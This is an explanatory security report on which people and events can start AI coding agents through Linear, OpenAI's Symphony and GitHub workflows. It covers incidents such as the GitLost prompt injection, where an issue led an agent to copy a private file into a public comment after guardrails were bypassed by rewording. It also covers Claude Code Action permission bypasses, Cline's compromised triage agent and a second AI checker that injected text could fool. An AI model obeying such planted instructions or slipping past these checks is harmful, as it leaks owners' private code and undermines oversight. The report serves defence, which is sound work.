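A workspace administrator installs the agent once and chooses the teams it can work with, and the installation determines which actions it may take. After that, any user with access to those teams can delegate issues to the agent or mention it. The agent cannot sign in to Linear's app, use administrative functions or manage users. Linear doesn't check whether the person who delegates could have done the agent's work, and often couldn't, because it hosts the tickets while the code is usually on another service with its own roles. A customer-support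 employee, for example, could have good reason to belong to a Linear team but no access to the company's code.

The check that protects the code therefore has to take place on the other service. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* describes an integration in which assigning a Linear issue to Copilot produces a draft pull request on GitHub. Installing it requires both an owner of the GitHub organisation and an administrator of the Linear workspace. GitHub's general rule would require the person who assigns the issue to have write access, but the announcement doesn't explain how GitHub identifies that person. GitHub's *Application card* says people can also assign tasks to Copilot from Jira, Slack and Microsoft Teams. An organisation that connects any of these services needs to find out whether GitHub checks the individual each time or relies on the permission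 an administrator gave at installation.

Linear also lets a workspace or a team write guidance that agents receive with every issue, for example about which repository to use. If the two conflict, the team's guidance takes priority. With Copilot, guidance can also select the model, a customised agent and the branches it works on. By the definition used so far, guidance is partly a trigger field, since it changes what the agent does on every later ticket. However, it offers weak protection, because Linear passes the text along and each agent's maker decides how to apply it. Denying the agent permission to access the payments repository would be much safer than asking it in the guidance to leave that code alone.

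### Symphony and the status of a ticket

Symphony came from an OpenAI team that had decided to write none of its code by hand. Its engineers each ran several Codex sessions, and most could manage three to five before switching between them became painful. Kotliarskyi and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck, so they stopped supervising sessions and let the agents take work from the tracker, where "every open task gets an agent".

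Symphony itself is mainly a written specification. OpenAI supplies one working version as an example, but it doesn't plan to maintain Symphony as a product and encourages readers to have their own coding agent build a version from the document. The rules are therefore defaults that each organisation can change. In outline, the service works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, Symphony reads a Linear project and collects the tickets with an active status, which by default means "Todo" or "In Progress".
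2. It leaves out tickets that already have an agent, along with any "Todo" ticket that is waiting for another unfinished ticket. It sorts the rest by priority and then by age, and runs up to ten agents at once by default.
3. It creates a separate directory for each ticket and combines the ticket's contents with a template to produce the agent's instructions.
4. After each turn of work, it reads the status again. If the ticket is still active, the agent continues, for up to 20 turns in one session by default. After a normal finish, Symphony checks once more whether the ticket needs another session.
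5. If the status becomes a finished one, such as "Done", Symphony stops any agent still running and deletes the directory. If it becomes something else, such as "Human Review", Symphony stops the agent but keeps the directory.

If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it after a delay. A ticket's status determines both when an agent starts and when it stops. Priority and the links between dependent tickets also act as trigger fields, because they determine which tickets get an agent first and which have to wait. Labels go into the ticket's record and can appear in the agent's instructions, but they don't affect whether the agent starts.

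None of Symphony's conditions for starting an agent depends on who wrote the ticket, who is assigned to it or who last changed its status. Its record of each ticket includes the title, description, priority, status, labels and dates, but none of those names. An organisation that wanted to let only certain people start agents would first have to fetch the names from Linear. Under the default rules, anyone who can move a ticket in the project to "Todo" can start an agent with whatever powers the organisation has given it.

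OpenAI's team regarded this openness as a benefit. Its product manager and designer file feature requests directly, without opening the repository or managing a Codex session, and get back a review package that includes a video of the feature working in the product. One engineer made three major changes from a phone in a cabin with poor wifi. This is legitimate delegation of the kind junior staff need, and it suits a small group of colleagues who trust one another. The video helps a reviewer judge whether the feature works, but it can't show what else the agent changed in the code, so somebody who can read the code still has to check it.

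The specification requires no particular sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach) and no particular rule about when the agent must ask a person for permission. Implementers should document their choices, and a request for approval must not leave a run waiting forever. The specification's example for a high-trust setting approves every command and file change automatically, and treats a run as failed if the agent asks a question. In that configuration, moving the ticket is the last human decision before the agent finishes its work. The specification also requires each agent to start in its own ticket's directory, which keeps tickets from interfering with one another but doesn't limit what the agent can reach over a network.

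An optional tool also lets the agent send any query or change to Linear through Symphony's account. The tool hides the account's token from the agent, which reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't limit what the agent may change. Linear would presumably record those changes under Symphony's account, so the ticket's history wouldn't identify the person whose request led to them. Agents use such access to update tickets and create new ones. InfoQ (2026) reports that a human developer remains responsible for reviewing the new tickets before Symphony assigns them. The specification's conditions don't include this review, so the team has to arrange it, for example by keeping new tickets in a status that doesn't start an agent.

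A file called WORKFLOW.md contains the list of active statuses and the template for the agent's instructions. Teams keep this file in the repository with their code, so they can review changes to what starts an agent just as they review changes to the program. In this respect, Symphony is more open to inspection than Copilot's automations. Symphony applies a new version of the file without a restart, so anyone who can change the file on the machine where Symphony runs can change the rules for every later run.

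Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests on some OpenAI teams rose 500%, to six times the earlier number, in the first three weeks. They don't give the starting numbers or results for the other teams. They also found that people tried more experimental tasks once each attempt took so little effort, so some of the extra changes may be work that nobody would have requested earlier. The figure is a reasonable sign that tickets can keep many agents busy, but it doesn't measure how useful the changes were or how carefully anyone reviewed them.

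### Limits that GitHub administrators can set

Each of these checks covers only one product. If a repository uses Claude Code Action and also has an older workflow that responds to labels without checking who set them, Claude Code Action will reject Marek's label but the older workflow will still act on it. An administrator would have to read every workflow file to find such a gap.

GitHub (2026) introduced workflow execution protections in June to address this kind of problem. They let administrators list who may trigger workflows and which events may start them, for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub applies the list before a run begins, so a badly written workflow file can't override it. In a March roadmap, GitHub (2026) had argued that large organisations need finer control over how repository access relates to running workflows. Previously, someone with write access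 could edit a workflow file and have GitHub run the edited version. Administrators can now let a person contribute code without letting them start workflows.

The list of actors can include individual users, roles, apps and Copilot. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, every user with write access can trigger workflows by default. The default is more open than that, because an outsider's new issue also starts any workflow that listens for new issues. Administrators can test a rule in an evaluation mode, which shows what the rule would block without blocking anything.

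These rules are too coarse to control which labels start an agent. If an administrator allows only people with write access to trigger workflows, and GitHub applies that rule to issue events, Marek's label will no longer start an agent. But Lena's bug report will also stop getting its automatic reply, because she is the actor in that event. GitHub documents rules for actors and for kinds of event, and plans to add more, but it has none yet for a particular label. A rule that allows Copilot as an actor also applies equally to requests from Aisha and from anyone else, because it is based on the account that caused the event.

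On July 28, 2026, GitHub added another safeguard for public repositories. It now holds workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), someone with write access must approve a held run in a logged-in web session before it can continue. GitHub hasn't disclosed how it identifies these runs or how often it expects to be wrong, so a project can't count on the safeguard to catch a particular misuse. The safeguard also doesn't cover runs that Copilot's automations start, since those automations work only in private and internal repositories. TechRepublic advises owners to decide in advance who will review held runs, and to have that person check who started the run, which permissions it requests and whether anyone has changed the workflow files.

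## How GitHub's agentic workflows compute trust from labels and reactions

A label can also determine what an agent reads once it has started. GitHub has published unusually explicit rules for this in its Agentic Workflows system. Users describe a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues or working out why a test failed, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary GitHub workflow that runs a coding agent. GitHub opened the system as a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026) and made it generally available on October 28 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

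Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, an agent that read a stranger's bug report would lose the right to change the code. GitHub instead tries to keep the untrusted report away from the agent, an approach it calls integrity filtering. The workflow's author sets a minimum trust level. When the agent requests issues, pull requests or comments, a separate program called the gateway determines each item's trust level, removes those below the minimum and passes on the rest. It logs each removal with the item's author and the reason.

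The gateway checks who wrote an item and whether the project has accepted it, rather than relying on a scan of the text. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that attackers learn to get around scans by rephrasing their instructions or splitting them across fields, and that a stricter scan also rejects more harmless text.

### Five levels

GitHub defines the levels as follows, from most trusted to least.

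| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits in the main version, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch of the public repository itself; everything in a private repository; items by recognised bots and by users the project lists as trusted |
| Unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
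| None | Everything else, including items by people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Items by users the project has blocked |

The minimum can be any level except "blocked", and the gateway always removes blocked items. GitHub recommends "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code and "unapproved" for sorting the community's issues. A spam detector needs a minimum of "none" because it has to see everything, but GitHub advises against applying the detector's output without review.

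A level is based on where an item came from, so it may not reflect what the item contains. If Aisha pastes a stranger's error log into her own issue, the log becomes "approved" along with the rest of her text. GitHub Next acknowledges a more serious case, in which an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and everything the attacker posts gets the maintainer's level.

### The rules applied to five items

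A project can list approval labels, which raise an item's level, and refusal labels, which lower it. The gateway starts from the base level in the table above and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the project has blocked the author, the level is "blocked".
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is "none".
3. If the project lists the author as trusted, the level is "approved", or the base level if that is higher.
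4. If the item has an approval label, the level is "approved", or the base level if that is higher.
5. Otherwise, the base level stands.

Suppose the invoice project sets a minimum of "approved", with "safe-for-agent" as an approval label and "needs-security-review" as a refusal label. Lena has never contributed to the project.

| Item | Base level | What decides | Final level | Does the agent see it? |
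|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's bug report | None | Base level | None | No |
| Her report with "safe-for-agent" | None | Approval label | Approved | Yes |
| Her report with both labels | None | Refusal label | None | No |
| A blocked user's report with "safe-for-agent" | None | Blocked author | Blocked | No |
| A newcomer's pull request that Tomás merged | Merged | Base level | Merged | Yes |

The order favours caution, since anyone in the project who can add labels and is worried about Lena's report can add the refusal label without first finding out who approved it. However, a refusal label lowers an item only to "none", so a workflow whose minimum is "none" will still read it. The name of one of GitHub's sample refusal labels, "do-not-automate", therefore overstates the label's effect.

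The newcomer's change gets the highest level because somebody with power over the code accepted it. That trust doesn't extend to the newcomer's other work, so their next issue would have a base level of "unapproved" and this agent wouldn't see it.

### Who may react and who may label

Comments on GitHub can't carry labels, so a maintainer who wants the agent to read a stranger's comment needs another way to mark it. Projects can turn on a feature that uses emoji reactions for this. A thumbs-up or heart then raises an issue or comment to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". The workflow's author can change these defaults.

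GitHub counts a reaction only if the person who reacts has a minimum level of their own. The default is "approved", so only reactions from owners, members and collaborators count, and Lena can't promote her own report by giving it a heart. The condition concerns a person's association with the project and doesn't require write access. Marek would presumably meet it, since a project normally makes somebody a member or collaborator before giving them the triage role.

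GitHub documents no such condition for labels. It describes an approval label as a signal from a trusted reviewer, but the rule checks only whether the item has the label. Anyone with the triage role can add it, and so can a program with permission to edit issues. GitHub Next's sample configuration uses "triaged" as an approval label. A busy project might already have a bot that adds this label to every new issue, which would approve strangers' text that no person had read. A project is safer with a new label that it uses only for approval and that its bots don't apply.

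This matters less than it would for a label that starts an agent. Marek's approval label lets the agent read Lena's report, but it doesn't by itself start a run or give the agent more write access. Many projects will want triagers to approve outside reports, because otherwise a maintainer has to read every one before the agent can.

It is also unclear from the documentation whether a maintainer's heart reaction can restore an issue that has a refusal label. GitHub's five rules don't mention reactions. GitHub Next gives an order that includes reactions but leaves out refusal labels. In that order, a disapproving reaction overrides trusted authors, approval labels and endorsing reactions, and a block overrides everything. A project that uses both reactions and refusal labels would need to test how they interact.

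Organisations can also add to the lists of users and labels through settings that apply across many workflows. A security team can use these settings to block an account in all of those workflows at once, but an individual workflow file may not show every label that counts as approval.

### Defaults and what the filter misses

If a workflow in a public repository sets no minimum, GitHub applies "approved". Private and internal repositories get no automatic filter. Setting the minimum to "approved" there would change little, since every item in a private repository already has that level unless it has a refusal label or a blocked author. This default is reasonable if only colleagues write in the tracker, but a company that copies customers' emails into private issues would give outsiders' text the same trust level as its employees'.

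The public default was the same in May and late July 2026. GitHub's *Example*, a July guide to automated maintenance, recommends the Repo Assist workflow for sorting incoming issues, with the minimum lowered to "unapproved". By GitHub's table, Repo Assist still wouldn't receive Lena's report, because she has no history with the project and her report's level is "none". This conflicts with GitHub's description of the workflow as receiving all incoming content, including content from untrusted users. A project that relies on Repo Assist to catch every report needs to lower the minimum further or check the log of removed items.

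The filter applies to what the agent fetches through the gateway. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes another route by which text from the event that started the run can reach the agent. GitHub cleans this text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites and converting HTML tags, but instructions in ordinary English would survive, and GitHub documents no check of the author's level.

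Steps that run before the agent get a simpler filter, which applies the minimum level but ignores the lists of users and labels. A refusal label on one of Aisha's issues therefore hides it from the agent but not from those earlier steps.

### What the agent may write

Integrity filtering governs what the agent reads. A separate set of rules, called safe outputs, governs what it writes. The agent's own job has read-only permissions, so when the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it can only record a request. After the agent has finished, the system handles the requests in stages:

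1. It rejects any kind of change that the workflow's author didn't list.
2. It enforces limits on quantity, such as three pull requests in one run, and removes unwanted content such as passwords and some links.
3. A second AI agent, which has no write permissions, examines the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops and writes nothing.
4. Separate jobs make the remaining changes. Each has only the permissions for its own kind of change, so the job that posts comments can't alter code.

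GitHub designed this on the assumption that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The limits on kind and quantity hold even if someone has completely misled the agent, because they don't depend on a model's judgement. The second agent offers weaker protection. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first, with different instructions, so text that misled the first could also mislead the second.

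According to Rojas, a workflow's author can also require a person to review the requests before any of the writing jobs run. These protections depend on how the author sets up the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. In its default strict mode, GitHub's compiler rejects direct write permissions.

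Safe outputs control the form of a comment much better than where its contents came from. GitHub Next built integrity filtering on decentralised information flow control, a method that could cover both. Each agent *a* and resource *r* has a set of secrecy tags, *S*, which record private sources, and a set of integrity tags, *I*, which record trustworthiness. Two rules apply:

- *a* may read *r* only if *S*(*r*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊇ *I*(*a*).
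- *a* may write to *r* only if *S*(*r*) ⊇ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*r*) ⊆ *I*(*a*).

The minimum level implements the integrity half of the reading rule. If an agent may read a private repository, *S*(*a*) contains that repository's tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so *S*(*r*) ⊇ *S*(*a*) is false and the agent may not write there. Full enforcement would prevent the agent from copying private material into a public comment. The system recorded secrecy tags but didn't enforce the rules about them when GitHub Next described it, and GitHub Next said the filter could not prevent leaks between repositories.

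### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, disclosed a leak of this kind. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow in a public repository that started when an issue was assigned. The workflow read the issue's title and text, could post comments, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers opened an issue containing instructions for the agent. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment.

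GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording the instructions. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the leak was a demonstration and exposed one private README, a file that introduces a project.

An outsider can't normally assign an issue, so an assignment suggests that somebody in the project has looked at the issue. In this case automation assigned the issue, so anyone who could open one could start the agent. Noma found that workflows with other triggers leaked in the same way. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi attributes the problem to a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from.

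Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. Shortly after the disclosure, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. GitHub's documentation also lacked the warning Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories.

The Next Web reported that the flaw had no code fix. That may be true of prompt injection in general, but this leak also needed a workflow with far more access than its job required. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reaches much the same view. Several settings bear on it:

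- **The token.** GitHub's ordinary token for a run works on one repository, so somebody must have given this workflow broader access. Without that access, the agent could not have fetched the private file, whatever the issue told it to do.
- **The list of repositories.** By default, an agent may read every repository that its token can reach. An author can narrow this to one repository or to public ones. GitHub's sample setting allows everything belonging to one organisation, which would not have helped here because the private repository belonged to the same organisation.
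- **The minimum level.** A minimum of "approved" should hide a stranger's issue from an agent that fetches it through the gateway. Levi's list of the workflow's settings doesn't include a minimum, and the text may have arrived with the event instead. His account therefore doesn't establish whether the filter failed or never applied.
- **The permitted outputs.** The author had allowed the agent to comment, and a README is ordinary text, so a check for passwords would probably find nothing wrong. A human reviewer could have stopped the comment, but only by recognising that the text was private.

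SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* summarises Noma's advice, which includes minimum permissions and restrictions on what agents can post publicly. The October release added enclaves, isolated environments that GitHub designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Enclaves should help projects whose agents need to read private code, but a workflow that only answers public issues doesn't need that access.

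## Incidents in which the system mistook who was asking

In the GitLost leak, an automation assigned the issue, but the assignment looked like a project member's decision. In other incidents, a run started or a change was trusted because a check on the requester tested something an outsider could satisfy, such as a name, a number or an account type. Some of these incidents involved no AI agent, but a project could easily use the same checks to decide whose ticket may start an agent.

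| Case | When | Attack or finding | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action accepted any app's account | Reported January 2026 | Researcher's finding | None |
| Claude Code Action's example workflow admitted everyone | Reported January 2026 | Researcher's finding, though attackers used variants of it | See Cline |
| Claude Code Action read issues that someone had edited | Fixed by June 2026 | Researcher's finding | None |
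| Cline, a coding agent, let anyone start its triage workflow | December 2025 to February 2026 | Researcher's finding, then an attack | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads |
| CodeBreach, in four Amazon repositories | August 2025 | Researchers' finding | None |
| A tool that merged updates from the Dependabot bot | Published May 2022 | Researcher's finding | None |
| Kong, a software company, trusted Dependabot's name | December 2024 | Attack | An unauthorised release with 202 downloads |
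| Commits forged in Dependabot's name | July 2023 | Attack | Malicious code in hundreds of repositories |

### App accounts in Claude Code Action

By default, Anthropic's action is supposed to let only people with write access start Claude. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that the action checked a human actor's access to the repository but accepted any actor whose account name marked it as a GitHub App. This made the check easy to pass, because anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue or pull request on a public repository even if nobody there has installed it. The exception had seemed reasonable because administrators choose which apps to install. The action should have checked what the app was allowed to do in the repository instead of relying on its account type.

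The action had a second check, which queried GitHub to confirm that the actor was a human user. This check ran when Claude was waiting for a mention, but not when the workflow file contained a standing instruction. The gap therefore affected workflows that start without a mention, such as those that sort new issues. RyotaK showed that an outsider who started such a run could use the text of an issue to get credentials with write access to the code. Anthropic had a workflow of this kind in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the code that other projects' workflows download.

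RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the flaw on January 12, 2026. Anthropic fixed it on January 16 by running the human check in both modes. It rated this flaw and the related ones 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. In June, The Hacker News reported no public sign that anyone had used the attack on Anthropic's action against a live target. RyotaK had demonstrated it only in his own test repositories.

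The fix interrupted some legitimate work. A project that tests Linux kernel patches found that its AI code reviews had stopped. A bot started those reviews, and the missing check had let it through. In a note linked to Anthropic's fix, one of the project's developers wrote that the project had "unknowingly relied on the bug". He repaired the workflow by listing the bots it should accept.

The reason Anthropic gives for a check can affect whether projects keep it. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* mentions only loops as a reason for checking that the requester is human, so a developer who knows that their bots can't cause a loop might allow every bot. But Anthropic's security document for the action gives security as the reason, and adds that a listed bot needs neither write access nor an installation on the repository.

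### An example workflow that admitted everyone

A workflow that sorts incoming issues has to respond to people like Lena, who have no role in the project. Anthropic's published example for this job therefore switched off the write-access requirement for all users, and Anthropic used the same setting in its own repositories. Better checks on who was asking would not have solved the problem, so the protection had to come from limiting what the run could do.

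Anthropic's documentation recommended this setting only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that can only write issues. RyotaK found three problems with that advice. Permission to write issues also lets a run edit or delete other people's issues. The run needs the key that pays for Claude, which is worth stealing. By default, the action also published a publicly readable summary of each run, which exposed any secret Claude included in it. Projects that copied the example had the same weaknesses.

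RyotaK reported these problems on January 17. Anthropic stopped publishing the summary by default, limited how Claude could use GitHub's command-line tool, and began removing secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts. The repairs took several rounds between February and April, as RyotaK found ways around some of them. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic's security document describes removing secrets as a best effort that reduces the risk without eliminating it.

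RyotaK still advises against the setting, even for a run with few permissions. He has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. The Hacker News is less restrictive, advising that a workflow that takes untrusted input should hold no secrets beyond the key for Claude and GitHub's temporary token, and should have no tools that could send data out. RyotaK's record is a good reason to prefer his advice where the repository also publishes software. A project that still wants an agent to sort strangers' reports would be better off with something like GitHub's safe outputs, in which the agent's own job can't write anything.

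The third weakness was that the action checked which account had opened an issue before it fetched the issue's text. Someone who could edit issues could change the text in between, and Claude would treat the new version as the trusted person's words. The action needed to check who was responsible for the text it read. Outsiders don't normally have permission to edit other people's issues, but a run started under the open setting could have it. An outsider could therefore have combined the two weaknesses to take over a repository.

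Anthropic now has the action ignore issues and comments that someone edits after the trigger. Before this change, the action had a check-to-use gap, an interval between approving something and acting on it in which it can change. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a later gap of this kind that people with the triage role could use.

### Cline's triage agent and the unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. On December 21, 2025, the company behind it added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. The workflow used Anthropic's GitHub action, configured so that any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. Claude could also run commands on the machine running the workflow. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that this setup left the workflow vulnerable to prompt injection.

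The run could read the code and write issues on GitHub, but it could not change the code. It shared a cache, a store of files that workflows keep so they don't have to download or build them again, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly versions. The nightly workflow used files from the cache and also held the keys for publishing Cline. Anyone who reviewed only the triage workflow's list of permissions would have missed this connection. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, reading a cache that the triage run could write to would have lowered the nightly workflow's integrity level, so it could no longer have published anything.

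Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* that he sent two more emails and a message to the chief executive over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys.

One replacement failed because Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Cline's staff then checked a page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working keys, including one for npm, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing key. It also said that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, which was true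 at the time.

On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Cline reports that the attack never affected its editor extensions.

The only change in the release was a script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline calls this benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nothing else in the release changed. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells software that monitors packages, considers it dangerous because OpenClaw keeps running in the background with broad access to the user's computer. Likhith's concern is reasonable even if OpenClaw is harmless, since the users had not agreed to give an agent that access.

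Cline's post-mortem shows that outsiders could start the triage agent, that this put the publishing keys at risk, and that the unauthorised release used a token Cline had failed to revoke. The evidence that the attacker got the token through the triage agent is weaker. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. He called the triage agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it, and he presumed that whoever published the February release had exploited the same weakness. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also says the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent, whereas The Hacker News states it as fact. The triage agent is still the most likely explanation, because it was open throughout the period in which somebody appears to have tampered with the cache.

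Cline removed the agent and stopped using caches in its publishing workflows. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends against caches in every release workflow in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, and cites Cline in the sheet's warning about AI assistants.

The registry's own check on the publisher also failed to stop the release, because it tested only whether the stolen token was valid, and it was. StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after publication because it came from a user account. According to Likhith, all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had come from a GitHub workflow that proved its identity to npm. If npm had accepted releases only from that workflow, the stolen token would have been useless for publishing.

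### Account numbers in CodeBreach

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service called CodeBuild that builds and tests code, for example when someone opens a pull request on GitHub. Building a stranger's code usually means running it, so a project can list the ID numbers of the GitHub accounts that may start a build. *CodeBreach*, by researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz, describes four AWS repositories in which the check on these numbers was too loose.

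The check accepted any account number that contained an approved number. If 48213 were approved, 174821366 would pass too. CodeBuild should have compared the whole number. GitHub assigns numbers in order, so newer accounts have longer numbers, and some of them contain an early maintainer's number. The mistake was easy to miss because a reviewer checking the list would have found only trusted maintainers.

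Wiz's researchers used the flaw to start a build in the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, which programs use to communicate with AWS services. They then gained administrator rights over the repository, stopped, and reported the problem. AWS's own web console uses the toolkit, so a malicious version could have affected a great many AWS customers.

Wiz reported the flaw on August 25, 2025. Two days later, AWS corrected the checks and revoked the credential the researchers had obtained. In September, it made credentials harder to reach from inside a build. Both companies published their accounts on January 15, 2026. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) reports that no inappropriate code entered the repositories, that customers were unaffected, and that the logs showed nobody else had used the flaw.

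AWS correctly attributes the flaw to the four projects' settings rather than to CodeBuild, which applied them as written. But the setting looked like a list of account numbers and worked as a text-matching pattern, and even Wiz's researchers had to read the documentation to confirm this. A service that expects account numbers would be safer if it compared them exactly by default. AWS has since added an option that holds a build until someone approves it in a comment on the pull request.

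Wiz had examined CodeBuild because of a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. According to Wiz, the attacker used a misconfigured CodeBuild project to put malicious code into a release of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code. The code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typing error.

### Workflows that trusted Dependabot's name

Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, opens a pull request when a library the project uses has a new version or a security fix. Most of these changes are routine, so some projects have a workflow that merges them automatically. To make sure a change is Dependabot's, the workflow may check that the event's recorded actor has the bot's name.

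An outsider can pass this check by getting Dependabot to act on a pull request, making Dependabot a confused deputy, a weakness that SonarSource warns of. BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* and Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* both recommend testing who opened the pull request. BoostSecurity also recommends testing whether it comes from a branch of the project's own repository.

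A pull request opened by Dependabot can still contain changes that Dependabot didn't make. NVD's *CVE-2022-29220 Detail*, a May 2022 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in a tool that approved and merged Dependabot's pull requests. Before version 3.2.0, the tool checked only the actor's name. Another program with permission to change the pull request could have added a commit and labelled it as Dependabot's, because Git (the system that records the changes) lets whoever makes a commit enter any author name. The tool should have verified the commit's cryptographic signature, which is much harder to forge. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw, and BoostSecurity now recommends the tool. NVD describes the attack as theoretical, and it would have required a program that already had access to the project's workflows.

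Kong, which makes software for managing traffic between programs, was attacked through a workflow's check for Dependabot. In August 2024, Kong changed the workflow so that Dependabot and certain trusted contributors could run tests with access to the project's secrets. On November 25, an anonymous researcher warned that an outsider could get the workflow to treat them as Dependabot. Kong replaced the secrets and reversed the change on the main version and all active branches, but missed some old, unused branches.

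In late December, an attacker opened a pull request against one of those old branches and obtained an access token. They then published a version of Kong's Ingress Controller, a tool for routing network traffic, with a cryptocurrency miner in it. Four users reported unusually high processor load on December 29. Kong confirmed the cause on January 2, 2025, removed the release after 202 downloads, and replaced the secrets again.

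Kong published a list of repairs, some of them still planned at the time. They included read-only permissions for workflows in its public repositories and a human step between building a release and publishing it. Kong also decided to stop reusing caches when publishing software, as Cline did a year later.

Kong and Cline were both attacked after trying to fix the problem. Kong left the old check on a forgotten branch, and Cline left one key active. When a project corrects the check on who may start its agent, other branches can still hold old copies of the workflow file. The project needs to look for those copies and replace every key that the faulty workflow could have exposed.

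GitHub has since made attacks like the one on Kong harder. TechRepublic reports that, since June 18, 2026, GitHub's standard tool for fetching a project's code has rejected common settings that bring an outsider's unreviewed code into a workflow run with access to secrets. The change doesn't cover every way of fetching such code, and projects that pin their workflows to an exact version of the tool don't get the protection until they update it.

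### Forged commits and stolen tokens

Between July 8 and 11, 2023, attackers used Dependabot's name to fool people as well, by labelling malicious commits as Dependabot's. *Surprise*, by the security software company Checkmarx, describes these commits in hundreds of public and private repositories, most of them belonging to users in Indonesia. The commits added a workflow that sent each project's secrets to the attackers and code that collected passwords people typed into the project's web pages.

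The attackers had stolen developers' personal access tokens. GitHub checked that each token was valid, but a valid token doesn't prove that its owner is using it. Dependabot's name made the commits look routine, so developers were less likely to examine them, but it gave the attackers no additional access. Checkmarx could not establish how the attackers got the tokens, but suspected malicious packages on the developers' computers.

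CNCF TAG Security's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software projects, says both that maintainers merged the commits and that the attackers used the stolen tokens to push commits directly. Checkmarx also describes direct pushes, and its account is better supported because it spoke to victims and reviewed one victim's access logs. The difference affects the remedy, because more careful review before merging wouldn't stop someone who can push without review.

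No single software fix ended the problem. Checkmarx recommended tokens with narrower permissions, which limit the damage if they are stolen. In August 2023, GitHub advised owners to review code changes, especially new workflow files, and to treat a compromised repository's secrets as stolen. Checkmarx said only enterprise customers could see a log of how their tokens had been used, which left other owners with little help in spotting misuse.

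In July 2026, GitHub began holding suspicious workflow runs in response to the same kind of attack. GitHub said attackers had recently used stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files, which then stole more credentials. Approving a held run requires a logged-in web session, so a stolen access token alone should not be enough to release it. The session provides new evidence that a trusted person is present, separate from the credential that triggered the run.

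GitHub has not disclosed how it chooses which runs to hold, and the hold has other limits. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's logged-in session could presumably approve the run, and GitHub warned about stolen sessions in 2023. The hold also does not cover private repositories, which the 2023 attackers reached too. It would not have stopped Cline's unauthorised release, because the attacker published directly to npm with a stolen token.

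### What case reports can establish

The CodeBreach case proves that an outsider could pass AWS's check and that a small correction to the setting was enough to close the gap. Other projects can look for the same mistake in their own settings without waiting for an attack.

Case reports can't show how common the failure is, because researchers choose where to look. Wiz examined CodeBuild after hearing of an attack on it. All four active AWS projects it found with public settings had the flaw, but four projects from one company can't show how common the flaw is among CodeBuild's customers. RyotaK says that many repositories inherited the open setting from Anthropic's example, but doesn't say how many.

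Failed attempts are also less likely to be reported. The Hacker News mentions one from February 2026, in which an automated attacker tried to mislead a Claude-based code reviewer and Claude refused. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed for each one that became public, so the published cases can't provide a success rate.

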